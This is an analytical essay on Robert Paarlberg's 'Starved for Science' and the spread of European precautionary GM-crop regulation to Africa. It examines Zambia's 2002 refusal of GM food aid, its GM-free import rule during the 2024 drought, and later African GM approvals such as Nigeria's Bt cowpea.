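# Paarlberg's Starved for Science and the export of precautionary regulation, from GM crops to AI

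## What Paarlberg argued in Starved for Science

In *Starved for Science* (2008), Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist at Wellesley College, blames rich countries, especially in Europe, for the fact that so few African farmers plant genetically modified (GM) crops. He argues that people in rich countries became well fed through modern farm science, turned against it, and then passed on both their dislike and their strict regulations to the governments of African countries, where most people are poor farmers. Critics of the spread of European AI rules to poorer countries now cite GM crops as a precedent, so it matters whether Paarlberg was right about them.

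Two of the five chapters of *Starved for Science* cover attitudes in rich countries. Two more cover the effects in Africa, one on the loss of support for farm research and one on GM crops, and the last covers drought-tolerant crops. The conclusion is titled "An Imperialism of Rich Tastes". Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind Asia's Green Revolution, and former US president Jimmy Carter wrote forewords. When the book appeared, South Africa was the only African country where farmers could legally plant GM crops.

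### GM crops and two ways of regulating them

A GM crop, or GMO, is a crop whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering, usually by adding a gene from another organism. Paarlberg's standard example is the Bt crop, which carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. This gene lets the plant make a protein that kills caterpillars feeding on it, so the farmer has less need to spray. Mammals digest the protein without harm, as Paarlberg explained in *Demon Seed*, a 2008 interview with the American magazine Reason.

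Paarlberg (2010) restated the book's case in a short article, *GMO foods and crops*, and listed four differences between the European and American approaches. The EU has separate laws for GM crops, while the United States applies the laws it already had for other foods and crops. The European approach also requires separate institutions, such as a national biosafety committee, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration and two other existing agencies screen both GM and non-GM products. European regulators can refuse a crop because of uncertainty alone, even over a hypothetical risk that nobody has tested for, whereas American regulators usually do not block a crop that has passed standard tests for toxicity, allergenicity and digestibility. The EU also requires labels on products with GM content, which the United States did not at the time. That difference has narrowed since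 Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, although the draft rules disappointed the campaigners who appear in *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (2023).

Precautionary regulation here means regulation that can block a product because its risks are uncertain, without evidence of harm. Paarlberg's argument depends mostly on this power to refuse. In an African country that has adopted such regulation, he wrote, a seed developer needs the biosafety committee's permission for every field trial. To get a commercial release, or official permission to sell or give the seed to farmers, the developer must then submit a dossier with the plant's molecular description, laboratory tests for food safety and the trial results. The committee can approve, refuse, ask for more data or do nothing, and if it does nothing the seed stays illegal. In an earlier essay, *Reinvigorating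 Genetically Modified Crops* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), he explained that officials so often do nothing because approving no crops hides a lack of technical staff and attracts no criticism. A screening procedure can therefore work as a ban in a country with few specialists, even if nobody decided to impose one.

The international version of the precautionary rule is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of living GM organisms across borders. Delegates adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. The treaty (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*) requires notice to the importing country before the first shipment of GM seed for planting. The importing government has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count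 as consent. Article 10.6 lets a government act to avoid possible harm without scientific certainty, which in practice means it may refuse the seed. Article 2.4 lets countries be stricter still, but the treaty does not require any government to refuse a shipment.

### Why Europe is cautious, on Paarlberg's account

Paarlberg argues that Europeans restrict GM crops mainly because the crops do nothing for most of them, not because they think the crops are dangerous. The first GM crops, which reached the market in 1995 and 1996, cut the cost of controlling insects and weeds for growers of cotton, maize and soybeans. Europe has few such growers, and the food didn't taste better, look better or have better nutrition, so most Europeans lost nothing by blocking the crops.

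Paarlberg's evidence is how Europe treats the same technology in medicine. By 2006 the European Medicines Agency had approved 87 recombinant drugs, made with genetically engineered bacteria or hamster cells. It approved them even though clinical trials had shown that many raised the risk of heart disease, cancer or stomach illness, and their long-term effects were uncertain. Paarlberg observed that fewer than 1% of Europeans stood to gain directly from GM crops, while all of them might one day need the drugs.

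This is good evidence that regulators will accept risks for the sake of a large benefit. It is weaker evidence about precaution, because drugs made by engineered bacteria differ from GM crops in more than who benefits. The bacteria stay in a factory, while a GM crop grows outdoors and sheds pollen. Trials also measure a drug's harms and benefits in actual patients, so regulators can weigh one against the other. The lack of benefit to shoppers does not explain why the United States accepted GM crops, since American shoppers gained no more from Bt maize than European shoppers did. The difference must come from the farmers, who were numerous enough in the United States to defend the technology. Paarlberg had also argued in Issues in Science and Technology that European officials, having under-regulated mad cow disease and dioxin contamination, hoped to win back trust by over-regulating GM foods.

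Paarlberg's argument depends on the crops being safe, since otherwise European caution would need no special explanation. For evidence of safety he relied mainly on European scientists. In 2001 the EU's research directorate summarised 81 EU-funded studies carried out over 15 years and reported no new risks to health or the environment from the GM plants developed so far. The French academies of science and of medicine reached similar conclusions in December 2002. In 2003 Britain's Royal Society found no credible evidence that GM foods were more harmful than other foods, and the British Medical Association, which had earlier withheld judgement, endorsed that view in 2004. The German academies added that insect-resistant GM maize was probably healthier than ordinary maize, because insect damage lets in toxic fungi. The International Council for Science examined about 50 studies and found no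 evidence that the GM crops then available had harmed the environment.

Robert Munson, reviewing *Starved for Science* for the US Air Force's Strategic Studies Quarterly, accepted the argument in general but wondered whether ten years was long enough to judge. Farmers have now grown GM crops for about thirty years, and the consensus on their safety has held. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale posed greater risks to human health than conventional ones. The Academies also found no conclusive evidence of environmental damage, though they described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers. The consensus covers the crops that regulators have examined and can't establish that every future crop will be safe. Opposition has also continued despite it. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a 2026 review, gives the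 example of golden rice, a GM rice that supplies vitamin A, which the Philippines approved in 2021 and a court there halted in 2024.

If the crops are safe, a rule that delays or blocks them leaves only a foregone benefit, the gain people miss by not having a useful product. That loss is small for Europe. In Africa about 60% of people farm, and in a statement to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2008, Paarlberg put their yields at a tenth of Europe's and a third of those in Asia's developing countries. The same rule therefore does far more harm in an African country than in France. This is the most durable part of the book's argument, and it does not depend on how the rule got to Africa.

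### The five channels of influence

Paarlberg named five channels through which European rules reached African governments: bilateral aid, multilateral assistance, campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), trade and culture.

Relative to the size of their economies, African governments depend on aid four times as heavily as the rest of the developing world, and Europe gives Africa three times as much as the United States does. Paarlberg wrote that European donors used this money to encourage governments to draft precautionary laws. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he had named the Dutch, the Danes and the Germans as the donors who pressed for ratification of the Cartagena Protocol. The three-to-one ratio shows how much leverage Europeans had, but not how much they used it.

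Multilateral assistance came mainly through a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) programme that helped countries write national biosafety frameworks. Its money came from the Global Environment Facility, a fund to which European governments contribute about three times as much as the United States. By October 2006, 23 African governments had completed a framework, and all of them except South Africa had started with no GMO rules. Of the 23, 21 chose what UNEP called the "Level One" approach, with binding laws passed by parliament. *Best practices for acceptability of GM crops field trials conclusions* (2024) confirms the programme's reach, reporting that most African countries developed their frameworks under it between 2001 and 2004. Of the five channels, this one has the most direct evidence, because the advisers, the money and the resulting documents can all be identified. But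 a binding law is not necessarily strict, since a parliament can pass one that requires regulators to decide quickly. The figure of 21 out of 23 counts the governments that chose binding laws and doesn't show how many crops they then refused.

Two Amsterdam-based groups, Greenpeace International and Friends of the Earth International, led the NGO campaigns. At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, Friends of the Earth coached African partner groups to sign an open letter warning that GM crops might cause allergies and cancers. Two Dutch organisations, along with Belgian, German and British groups, paid for a "small farmers march" whose leader, Paarlberg noted, was not a farmer. NGOs also sent warnings to Zambia, which refused GM food aid that year. Paarlberg had conceded in 2003 that biotechnology companies spent far more on promotion than the NGOs did, but in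 his view the NGOs got free publicity from protests and lawsuits.

Trade influenced African governments through their fear of losing European customers. Africa's farm exports to Europe were six times as large as those to the United States, and in 2000 private European buyers stopped taking Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten GM maize from South Africa. Governments acted on this fear even though Paarlberg thought the actual risk of losing sales was small, since South Africa planted GM crops and its food sales to Europe kept growing.

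The cultural channel is the hardest to measure. African policymakers have often studied in Europe, send their children to school there and tend to take European practice as best practice. Paarlberg quoted a Kenyan opponent of GM crops who reasoned that Europeans had more knowledge and education, so there must be something behind their refusal. He also pointed out that Latin American governments, with closer ties to Washington, mostly followed the American approach, and that the only Asian country to have approved GM maize was the Philippines, a former American colony. This comparison suggests that governments copy the powers they are close to, so the countries that accepted GM crops were not obviously judging more independently than those that refused them.

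### The withdrawal of support for farm science

The book's second theme gets less attention than the first and fits less neatly with a story about Europe. African farmers lacked fertiliser, irrigation, roads and improved seed of any kind, GM or not. In a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives, Paarlberg blamed African governments, which spent only about 5% of their budgets on agriculture, and the donors who had stopped funding it. He documented the cuts made by his own country. In 1980 a quarter of American development aid went to agriculture; by 2007 the share at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was 1%. Between the mid-1980s and 2004 the agency's annual spending on farm research in Africa fell by nearly three quarters, to $15 million for the whole continent. The World Bank, drawing on a review of 188 studies, put the average return on such research at more than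 30% a year.

Paarlberg thought donors had neglected agriculture partly because low world food prices in the 1980s and 1990s had persuaded them that the food problem was solved. Hostility in rich countries to modern farming made the neglect easier to defend. He told Reason that private companies would not fill the gap, because poor farmers have too little money to interest seed companies and often grow crops those companies don't sell.

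This complicates the charge against European regulation. Even if every African government had adopted the American approach in 2000, farmers would still have needed someone to put useful genes into cassava, cowpea or local white maize, and someone to deliver the seed and fertiliser. Another witness at the hearing, Dr. Dillaha of Virginia Tech, called GM crops a valuable tool but not a complete solution, and recalled that the Green Revolution had worked only where farmers had water, fertiliser and skilled management. The book raises the question of how much of Africa's loss comes from regulation and how much from the missing research, but it doesn't really separate the two.

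### How well the causal claim holds up

Most of the evidence for European influence is circumstantial. Paarlberg shows that Europeans had the means to sway African governments and that those governments then chose rules like Europe's, and he infers that one led to the other. His best argument for this, given in the Reason interview, is that African governments hold GM crops to the European standard but don't hold their open-air food markets to European safety standards, because they know they must first deal with hunger and poverty. He took this difference as proof that their response to GM crops was not authentically African.

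The behaviour Paarlberg describes is odd, but governments could also have entirely domestic reasons for being lax about food markets and strict about GM seed. Strict hygiene rules in a food market immediately hurt traders and shoppers, while refusing a foreign company's seed that no local farmer has tried does no visible harm. Paarlberg's account of India and Brazil in the same interview fits this explanation. He said farmers in both countries planted GM seed illegally, liked the results and left their governments little choice but to approve it.

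In *Africa's biotechnology battle*, a review for *Nature*, the development researchers Ian Scoones and Dominic Glover (2009) agreed with Paarlberg about the underinvestment in African farming. They rejected as "not substantiated" his claim that outside opposition to GM crops had been the main influence on African governments. They pointed out that supporters of GM crops had lobbied just as hard. Companies flew officials and journalists to their headquarters, and the US government paid for programmes that trained African regulators and promoted its own model laws. They also thought he had neglected the support for biotechnology within Africa, including the work of an African Union expert panel. Barbara Glover, Akinbo and colleagues (2018) recount in *Strengthening regulatory capacity for gene drives in Africa* that the African Union later adopted the panel's report, *Freedom to Innovate*,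 which called for regulation to develop alongside the technology.

The point about American lobbying is strong, since Paarlberg's five channels count only European influence. But if both sides applied pressure and most governments ended up closer to Europe's position, that suggests Europe pressed harder or had more leverage. Scoones and Glover describe African policymakers as unwilling bystanders to a foreign tug-of-war, which gives them hardly more of a role than Paarlberg does. Paarlberg at least called the relationship a "codependency", in which African elites found it easier to follow Europe and Europeans enjoyed being imitated.

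A more direct test is to read the laws. In *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden*, Ongu, Olayide and colleagues (2023) compared the three African countries' rules with those of Sweden, an EU member, and interviewed regulators and researchers. They found that most African laws refer to the Cartagena Protocol and its parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, rather than mirroring EU directives. For example, Kenya and Nigeria define a GMO much as the Protocol does, while the EU's definition is broader. Their rules also differ on gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. By 2022, Kenya and Nigeria had exempted many gene-edited products that the EU still treated as GMOs. Field trials met no great obstacle either. The legal limit for a decision was 90 days in Uganda, 150 in Kenya and 120 in Sweden, though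 it could be as long as 270 in Nigeria.

These findings count against wholesale copying. They are weaker evidence against the other channels, because a government can cite a UN treaty in its statute and still refuse a crop for fear of losing European buyers. Ongu and colleagues found such a case in Kenya, where the biosafety authority declined to release a GM cut flower that had met every safety requirement. Its chairman later confirmed that the reason was the risk to flower sales in Europe. The delays they found also came at commercial release, as Paarlberg said they would. Other scholars side with him more openly. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (2022) cites the South African molecular biologist Jennifer Thomson, who likewise traced European influence on African policy to colonial history, aid, trade and education.

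### Whose precaution is in the Cartagena Protocol?

A defender of Paarlberg could answer that Europe shaped the Protocol, so a law that copies the Protocol indirectly adopts European precaution. Paarlberg had given a basis for this argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he noted that American officials attended the negotiations only as observers because the Senate had never ratified the parent convention. Before the final round, edie's *Battle of rhetoric as both EU and US say they want agreement* also reported that the EU was insisting on a role for the precautionary principle, while the United States warned that this might breach world trade rules.

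The history of the talks fits this answer badly. The main opponents of a strict treaty were the Miami Group of grain exporters, which included the United States, whatever its formal status. The Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries, was on the other side, and the EU negotiated as a separate bloc (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008*, 2008). After the talks broke down in February 1999, Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the Ethiopian official who chaired the African delegates, wrote an angry account of them in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations*. He complained that the Europeans often sounded like the developing countries but usually acted like the Miami Group. He said they had given way on the clause that expressed the essence of the precautionary principle and had resisted rules that would make exporters liable for damage.

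Egziabher was a party to the dispute and had good reason to shame the Europeans into changing their position, but other evidence supports the same account. The campaign group GRAIN recorded in *Sprouting up trade rush supersedes biosafety* that the EU joined the developing countries' coalition late. Enright's *United States*, a chapter on the American side of the talks, describes developing countries that had no experience with the technology and feared being left unprotected without a treaty. The final text is also consistent with this account. The African delegates had wanted the full notification procedure to cover human medicines, goods in transit and organisms for use in laboratories and factories, but the Europeans and the Miami Group both opposed this, and the final text (Centre for International Law) largely exempts all three.

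So the answer is only partly right. European support probably helped the precautionary clause survive American opposition in the last round, and European money later helped UNEP turn the treaty into national laws. But it is hard to describe the policy as imported from Europe, because in 1999 the African negotiators were asking for stricter rules than Europe would accept and had complained that the European version was too weak.

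## Zambia's refusal of food aid in 2002

In 2002, Zambia was short of food, but its government refused American maize because it contained GM grain. Both sides of the argument over European influence still cite this refusal, and Paarlberg's claim about that influence is easier to examine in one decision than across a continent.

### From the food shortage to the refusal

In early 2002 drought and floods ruined much of southern Africa's maize. Zambia harvested 602,000 tonnes, a quarter less than the year before, according to a joint assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Food Programme (FAO/WFP 2003). The harvest in Southern Province fell by 70%. Zambian farmers had also received their seed and fertiliser late, so the crop was at a vulnerable stage when the rain stopped, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2003), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.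 Noah Zerbe's *Feeding the famine?* (2004) put the number of Zambians affected at 2.9 million, about a quarter of the population, and the food aid they needed at 224,000 tonnes.

The United States was the largest donor to WFP's relief operation. It sent maize as whole grain, and because American grain handlers usually mix GM and conventional maize, any shipment could contain GM kernels. American and WFP officials told the Zambian government this in February and March 2002. The government didn't object at first, and in June the vice-president said Zambia would gladly take the maize that Zimbabwe had refused. A public debate then began, apparently with strong backing from the opposition party.

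On 12 August the government held a national consultation in Lusaka with farmers, church leaders, chiefs, NGOs and politicians, according to *GM food aid* by Third World Network, which campaigned against the shipments. Almost everyone spoke against GM food, but two University of Zambia scientists argued for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food* (2002). Four days later the government suspended all imports and distribution of GM food.

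The head of USAID responded by inviting seven Zambian scientists to the United States. They went in September and also visited South Africa and several European countries. They concluded in their report that the safety of GM food was not settled, that GM maize was likely to erode local varieties, and that planting it might endanger exports of baby corn, honey and organic food to Europe. On 29 October the government accepted their advice and made the refusal final.

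By early November Zambia had rejected 76,000 tonnes of maize, about a third of its estimated need, including 19,000 tonnes already stored in the country. GAO calculated that the rejected maize would have fed 1.5 million people for three months. Looters broke into several of the warehouses. WFP prepared to move its remaining 15,000 tonnes to Malawi and Zimbabwe, according to VOA's *Zambia Wants GM Food Out of Country* (2002).

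GAO also asked seven biotechnology experts to review the Zambian scientists' report. On health, two found it fair and accurate, two disagreed and three gave no answer. The experts generally agreed that GM maize would cross with conventional maize, but they disagreed about whether this justified a ban. Four suggested milling the grain.

### Why milling mattered

A maize kernel is both food and seed. If a family saved part of its ration and planted it, pollen from the plants could carry the added genes into neighbouring fields. Milled maize cannot grow, so milling protects local varieties and removes most of the threat to exports, but it does not address the fear of eating GM maize.

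Andrew Natsios, the head of USAID, thought the precaution was pointless: "Starving people do not plant seeds." Zerbe replied that farmers in Mexico had planted GM maize they received as aid. The State Department argued more convincingly that the kernels came from hybrids bred for American conditions and would probably grow badly in southern Africa.

Most of Zambia's neighbours settled on milling the grain. Jon Bennett, who led an evaluation of the relief effort, described their positions in Forced Migration Review. Zimbabwe would take some GM grain if millers in Bulawayo processed it before distribution. Mozambique also accepted domestic milling if donors paid for it. Malawi and Lesotho objected to whole grain in principle but took shipments that had already arrived or were on their way. Swaziland set no conditions. Zerbe inferred that these governments worried more about local crops and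 exports than about health, since their people would still eat the GM maize after milling.

Zambia also refused the milled maize, which the government would accept only for about 130,000 Angolan refugees in camps. Fear of cross-pollination therefore can't fully explain the refusal, because milled maize can't be planted.

### What frightened the Zambian government?

Paarlberg partly blames European campaigners for the refusal. Greenpeace told Zambian officials that organic sales to Europe would collapse if they let GM crops in. Genetic Food Alert warned of the "unknown and unassessed implications" of eating GM food, and a British group, Farming and Livestock Concern, claimed that GM maize could form a retrovirus similar to HIV. None of them had evidence, but the last claim must have been alarming in a country where about a fifth of adults had HIV. Because the health warnings were about eating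 the maize, they could explain why Zambia refused it even when milled. Paarlberg establishes that officials received the warnings, but he is less convincing on how far they believed them, because the officials had more respectable reasons for doubt.

Luke Mumba, a molecular biologist at the University of Zambia, told New Scientist that the seven scientists had consulted 150 organisations and researchers, and that the British Medical Association (BMA) had influenced them most (Coghlan (2003), in *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK*). In a 1999 policy paper, the BMA had written that nobody could yet know whether GM foods carried serious risks, and that any harm was likely to be irreversible. It was particularly concerned that antibiotic-resistance genes might spread from the crops to bacteria. Mumba thought Zambians respected the BMA because of their country's historical links with Britain.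 The BMA's Vivienne Nathanson protested that the BMA had never called GM crops harmful and said she saw no reason for Zambia to refuse the maize.

Mwananyanda Lewanika, who co-wrote the report, remembered the tour differently. In the Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002), he said Norway, which was hostile to GM food, had impressed the delegation most. Both accounts support Paarlberg's view that Zambians looked to Europe for guidance, although that guidance came more from a doctors' association and a government than from campaign leaflets. But the scientists left after the August suspension, so what they learned abroad can explain only why the government made the suspension permanent.

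Zerbe suggests in a footnote that Zambia's decision probably owed at least as much to its timing and the influence of Zambian maize producers as to health concerns. By the time the region had agreed on milling, he writes, forecasts pointed to a Zambian surplus, and farmers feared that American grain would arrive at harvest time and push down prices. He adds that Zambia's stand attracted more aid from Europe, which made American maize easier to refuse.

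The dates don't fit this account very well. Farmers in the region plant maize from about mid-November, so nobody could have had a proper forecast of the crop on 29 October. The 2003 harvest was 1.16 million tonnes, nearly double that of 2002, which may help explain why the government held to its decision. Timing is also a problem for the explanation based on European aid. GAO's figures show no confirmed EU donation to WFP's regional operation until October, when the EU pledged about 140,000 tonnes for all six countries. That was too late to influence the August suspension, though it could have made the final refusal less risky.

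For *Sovereignty, Risk and Biotechnology*, Bowman (2015) interviewed scientists, policymakers and aid workers who had taken part in the decision. He argues that the dispute was mainly about who controlled the technology, and less about different views of the risks. The Zambian state had lost much of its capacity for agricultural research, and people were unwilling to let in a technology that their own government could not regulate. Supporters of GM food made matters worse by talking to Zambian scientists as if they were members of the public.

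Evidence from 2002 supports Bowman. Zambian scientists said they had neither the expertise to judge the food nor the resources to monitor it, as Times Higher Education reported, and the country had no biosafety law. His account also explains why Zambia refused milled maize, since a government that can't test food can't check a donor's assurances. But officials looking back after a decade may prefer to remember a stand on principle, and Malawi and Mozambique accepted milled GM maize even though they hadn't approved the crop either.

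Domestic politics may explain the difference between them. A diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that the refusal was popular with the urban elite, who saw it as a test of national strength, while the hungry villagers who wanted the maize had little political power. President Levy Mwanawasa, who had called the food "poison", would have found it hard to accept the same maize as flour a few weeks later.

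### Was the fear for exports reasonable?

Paarlberg also attributes the refusal to trade concerns. Agriflora, a vegetable exporter, and the Zambia National Farmers Union wanted to protect sales of organic baby corn to Europe. In *Starved for Science*, Paarlberg writes that British supermarkets phoned Agriflora to warn that these sales would be at risk if GM food aid entered the country.

Paarlberg later estimated that Zambia had little export revenue to lose. In *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, Paarlberg (2006) listed every export that a nervous buyer might regard as GM, including meat from animals that could have eaten GM feed and honey from bees that could have visited GM flowers. He used 2003 trade figures to find where 16 African countries sold these products. Zambia's farm exports came to $119 million, of which about $5 million was on the list. About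 95% of that $5 million went to other African countries and 4% to Europe, so the European sales at risk were worth roughly $200,000.

Paarlberg's $200,000 estimate may not count baby corn, which Zambia's exporters were worried about. His list includes maize, maize flour and honey but doesn't mention baby corn. He also left out organic crops that have no GM version, although Greenpeace had told Zambians that all organic sales were in danger. The true figure could be several times larger and still be a small part of the country's exports.

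The Namibian beef case of 2000 shows why official reassurance did not end fears about exports to the EU. European buyers turned the beef away because the cattle's feed contained GM maize, although no EU rule required them to. On 28 August 2002 the European Commission's delegation in Zambia announced that growing GM maize would not affect a country's ability to export other farm products to the EU. This was legally correct, but a supermarket can drop a supplier for any reason. However, Paarlberg's 2006 article describes the Namibian case as the decision of a single importer.

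A risk this small can decide policy if the people who bear it are well organised. Agriflora and the farmers' union knew what they might lose and could tell the president, while the people who would have eaten the maize were scattered across remote districts. Accepting the maize also exposed the government to more blame than refusing it, because Zambians would have blamed the government if exports had then collapsed, but could blame the drought for hunger. The government could also reverse a refusal at any time, but it couldn't remove new genes from local maize once they had spread.

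These are fair reasons for caution about whole grain, and the neighbouring governments acted on them by asking for it to be milled. They don't explain why Zambia refused flour as well, unless its exporters thought European buyers would punish them for any GM food in the country. The Namibian case makes that fear understandable, but doubts about health, which the government could not settle for itself, explain the refusal more directly.

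### How the donors behaved

The United States made a compromise harder to reach. In July 2002 the State Department told its embassies to press governments in the region to accept food aid without restrictions, and American policy required any country that demanded milling to pay for it. American officials told GAO that milling the grain in the United States would double the cost of the aid and might suggest that whole GM maize was unsafe. Cost was a real problem, since WFP estimated that milling in South Africa could add up to $80 a tonne to distribution costs. The flour also kept for three months instead of twelve.

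Zerbe argues that the United States could have given cash. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize between them, though some of South Africa's was GM. Even American maize need not have been a problem, since American white maize was 99% guaranteed to be GM-free, according to a paper summary published by SARPN, a southern African poverty research network. Zerbe concludes that the real purpose of the aid was to spread GM crops in Africa and isolate Europe in the trade dispute over them.

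He is right that alternatives existed, but the evidence about motive is weaker. The United States had given food in kind for nearly 50 years, and Zambia had accepted American maize for years without complaint, so the 2002 shipments need not have been part of a special plan. The United States also changed what it sent. GAO's report lists 74,500 tonnes of American food for Zambia, including 30,000 tonnes of sorghum and bulgur wheat and 26,500 tonnes of whole maize. American officials were tactless. One said "beggars can't be choosers", and the ambassador to the UN food agencies, Tony Hall, called the refusal a crime against humanity.

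European officials were less obstructive than the Americans claimed. Zerbe writes that the EU officially refused to state that GM foods were safe, but in the August statement the Commission's delegation said that EU scientists had found no evidence of harm to health from the GM maize varieties they had assessed. It also suggested that African governments could save time by using existing evaluations. But the statement came twelve days after Zambia's suspension, and the EU had approved no new GM food since 1998. The Zambians could reasonably give more weight to that record than to the delegation's statement.

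The UN agencies added to the confusion. FAO's director-general incorrectly wrote that the Cartagena Protocol recommended milling any food aid that might contain GM grain. FAO issued a correction, but its representatives in Malawi and Zimbabwe then gave similar advice. On 23 August FAO, WFP and the World Health Organization jointly declared that the maize was unlikely to endanger health. The word "unlikely" did not reassure Mwanawasa, who objected that the UN agencies had done no safety assessments of their own.

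### What the refusal cost

The refusal interrupted aid at a bad time, and replacement food came slowly. Bennett reported in FMR that the regional dispute over GM maize delayed supplies to vulnerable people by at least a month. Third World Network, citing Reuters, noted that by 7 October, seven weeks after the suspension, 12,000 tonnes of GM-free maize had begun to arrive and WFP was looking for another 16,000 tonnes. The two amounts together would have replaced little more than a third of the maize that Zambia rejected.

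By November WFP had reached only 45% of the people it meant to feed in Zambia, according to its own evaluation (WFP 2003). But the share was lower in Mozambique (40%), Lesotho (35%) and Zimbabwe (30%), which were all willing to take GM maize in some form. Late donations and poor transport held back the whole operation, so the refusal can explain only part of Zambia's shortfall. That part could still be large, since GAO found that the rejected maize considerably exceeded the shortfall in cereals for Zambia between July and December.

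Commercial imports and food aid together eventually more than covered Zambia's national cereal deficit for the year to March 2003, but much of this food never reached the villages. In a survey of 48 villages, fewer than 10% reported that maize was readily available. Between August and December 2002, 78% of the Zambian households in another survey ate fewer meals and 58% went a whole day without food. Distributions were still behind in the first months of 2003, when 2.77 million people needed aid, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Southern Zambia still reliant on food aid* (2003).

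Guy Scott, a former Zambian agriculture minister, had warned that the NGOs which praised the refusal would have a "body count" on their consciences. Neither GAO nor WFP attributed any deaths in Zambia to the refusal, and no published study appears to have done so since. WFP concluded that there was never a famine in the region during the operation. It found no appreciable rise in acute malnutrition outside parts of Mozambique, but it did find that families in Zambia had used up their assets. The nutrition surveys covered young children but not adults, and GAO cautioned that they could have missed pockets of severe hunger. Zambians therefore lost a real benefit when the government refused the aid, but the available evidence is of hunger and lost assets, and it doesn't support the claim that the refusal killed large numbers of people.

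One good result of the dispute was that WFP made the largest local and regional purchase of food in its history, using cash from an unusually wide group of donors. Food bought nearby can arrive in one to three months, while food shipped by a donor takes three to five.

### The drought of 2024

Zambia kept its rule against GM maize in 2024, when a drought linked to El Niño cut the maize harvest by more than half, to 1.6 million tonnes, and the country needed to import about a million more. The government let private traders import maize only if it was certified GM-free, according to ReliefWeb's *Zambia Depends on Corn Imports to Maintain Food Security* (2024), a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report. That largely excluded South Africa, which had more than a million tonnes to export but grew over 85% of its maize from GM seed. Tanzania was the main remaining source.

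In *Zambia's insistence on GMO-free maize imports will hurt consumers' pockets*, Wandile Sihlobo predicted that Zambia would get less maize and pay more for it. Sihlobo is chief economist of South Africa's Agricultural Business Chamber and speaks for an industry that sells maize, though he argued that South African farmers would find other buyers anyway. He suggested that Zambia copy Zimbabwe, which imports GM maize and sends it straight to the mills, a compromise Zambia had rejected in 2002.

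Maize prices reached a record in February 2025, according to FAO's *Country Briefs Zambia* (2025). Between October 2024 and March 2025, nearly 5.6 million Zambians were in what food agencies call "crisis", and another 236,000 were in the more severe "emergency" category. FAO attributes the record price mainly to the drought, and also to a weak currency and higher electricity tariffs. It does not estimate the effect of the GM-free rule on the price. The rule very probably raised the price, because it kept buyers away from the largest surplus in the region, but the drought would have made maize expensive even without the rule.

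Good rains and a larger planted area brought the 2025 maize harvest to 3.6 million tonnes, matching the record of 2017. By June, prices were 30% lower than a year earlier, and FAO expected Zambia to become a net exporter again. Growing GM maize in Zambia was still illegal in mid-2024, but the government was revising its biosafety policy as a step towards a new law, which American officials expected to be less restrictive.

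## What happened to GM crops in Africa after the book

By 2010, only two countries south of the Sahara, South Africa and Burkina Faso, had commercially released a GM crop. By late 2026, eight had done so, not counting Burkina Faso, which has since abandoned its crop. If regulation was the main thing keeping GM crops from African farmers, the crops should have spread quickly wherever governments approved them.

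*Genetically modified crops in Africa* (Ipinyomi, Aliyu and colleagues, 2026) traces most of these approvals, and *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* (Zambrano, Wood-Sichra and colleagues, 2022) gives the areas planted.

| Country | GM crops with commercial release | Hectares planted |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Cotton, maize, soybean | 2,936,000 (2020) |
| Sudan | Cotton | 236,000 (2019) |
| Malawi | Cotton | 6,000 (2019) |
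| Nigeria | Cotton, cowpea, maize, soybean | 700 (2019, cotton only) |
| Eswatini | Cotton | 400 (2019) |
| Ethiopia | Cotton, maize | 300 (2019, cotton only) |
| Kenya | Cotton; approvals for maize and cassava caught up in litigation | No figure |
| Ghana | Cowpea | No figure |

South Africa had 92% of Africa's GM crop area and Sudan nearly all the rest. Malawi, Nigeria, Eswatini and Ethiopia together planted about 7,400 hectares, though most had only just approved GM cotton. Sudan shows how fast a crop can spread when farmers can get the seed. It approved a Chinese Bt cotton in 2012, private companies contracted farmers to grow it, and by 2020 it covered about 98% of the country's cotton land.

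### What the delay of Nigeria's cowpea cost

Cowpea, which Americans call black-eyed pea, is a staple in northern Nigeria. A caterpillar called the pod borer can destroy up to 80% of a crop. Nigerian scientists worked with public institutes abroad and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), a non-profit in Nairobi, to develop a Bt cowpea that resists the caterpillar. Field trials began in 2009, and the developers hoped to have seed for farmers by 2017. Nigeria registered the variety in December 2019, and farmers first planted it in June 2021.

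Before the release, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, estimated what a delay would cost. One of them, the biologist Jennifer Thomson, shares Paarlberg's view of European influence. They assumed that the new cowpea would raise yields by 12.5% and that its use would grow slowly at first, then faster, up to a ceiling of 40% after 20 years. Larger harvests would raise farmers' incomes and lower prices for consumers, and the researchers valued these gains at about $710 million in present money. They then added the benefit of better nutrition, counting $1,000 for each child saved from stunting (being far too short for one's age because of poor food or health).

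In this model, a year's delay pushes all the benefits back by a year, which makes them worth about 3.9% less at the paper's discount rate of 4%. Nigeria therefore loses $28 million in income and cheaper food, plus $5 million to $19 million in better nutrition, depending on how much extra food reduces stunting, for a total of $33 million to $47 million. Wesseler and colleagues also estimate that the delay causes between 100 and 3,000 deaths. That range is wide partly because they tried adoption ceilings of up to 100%. The dollar figures assume a 40% ceiling, so the highest death toll doesn't correspond to them.

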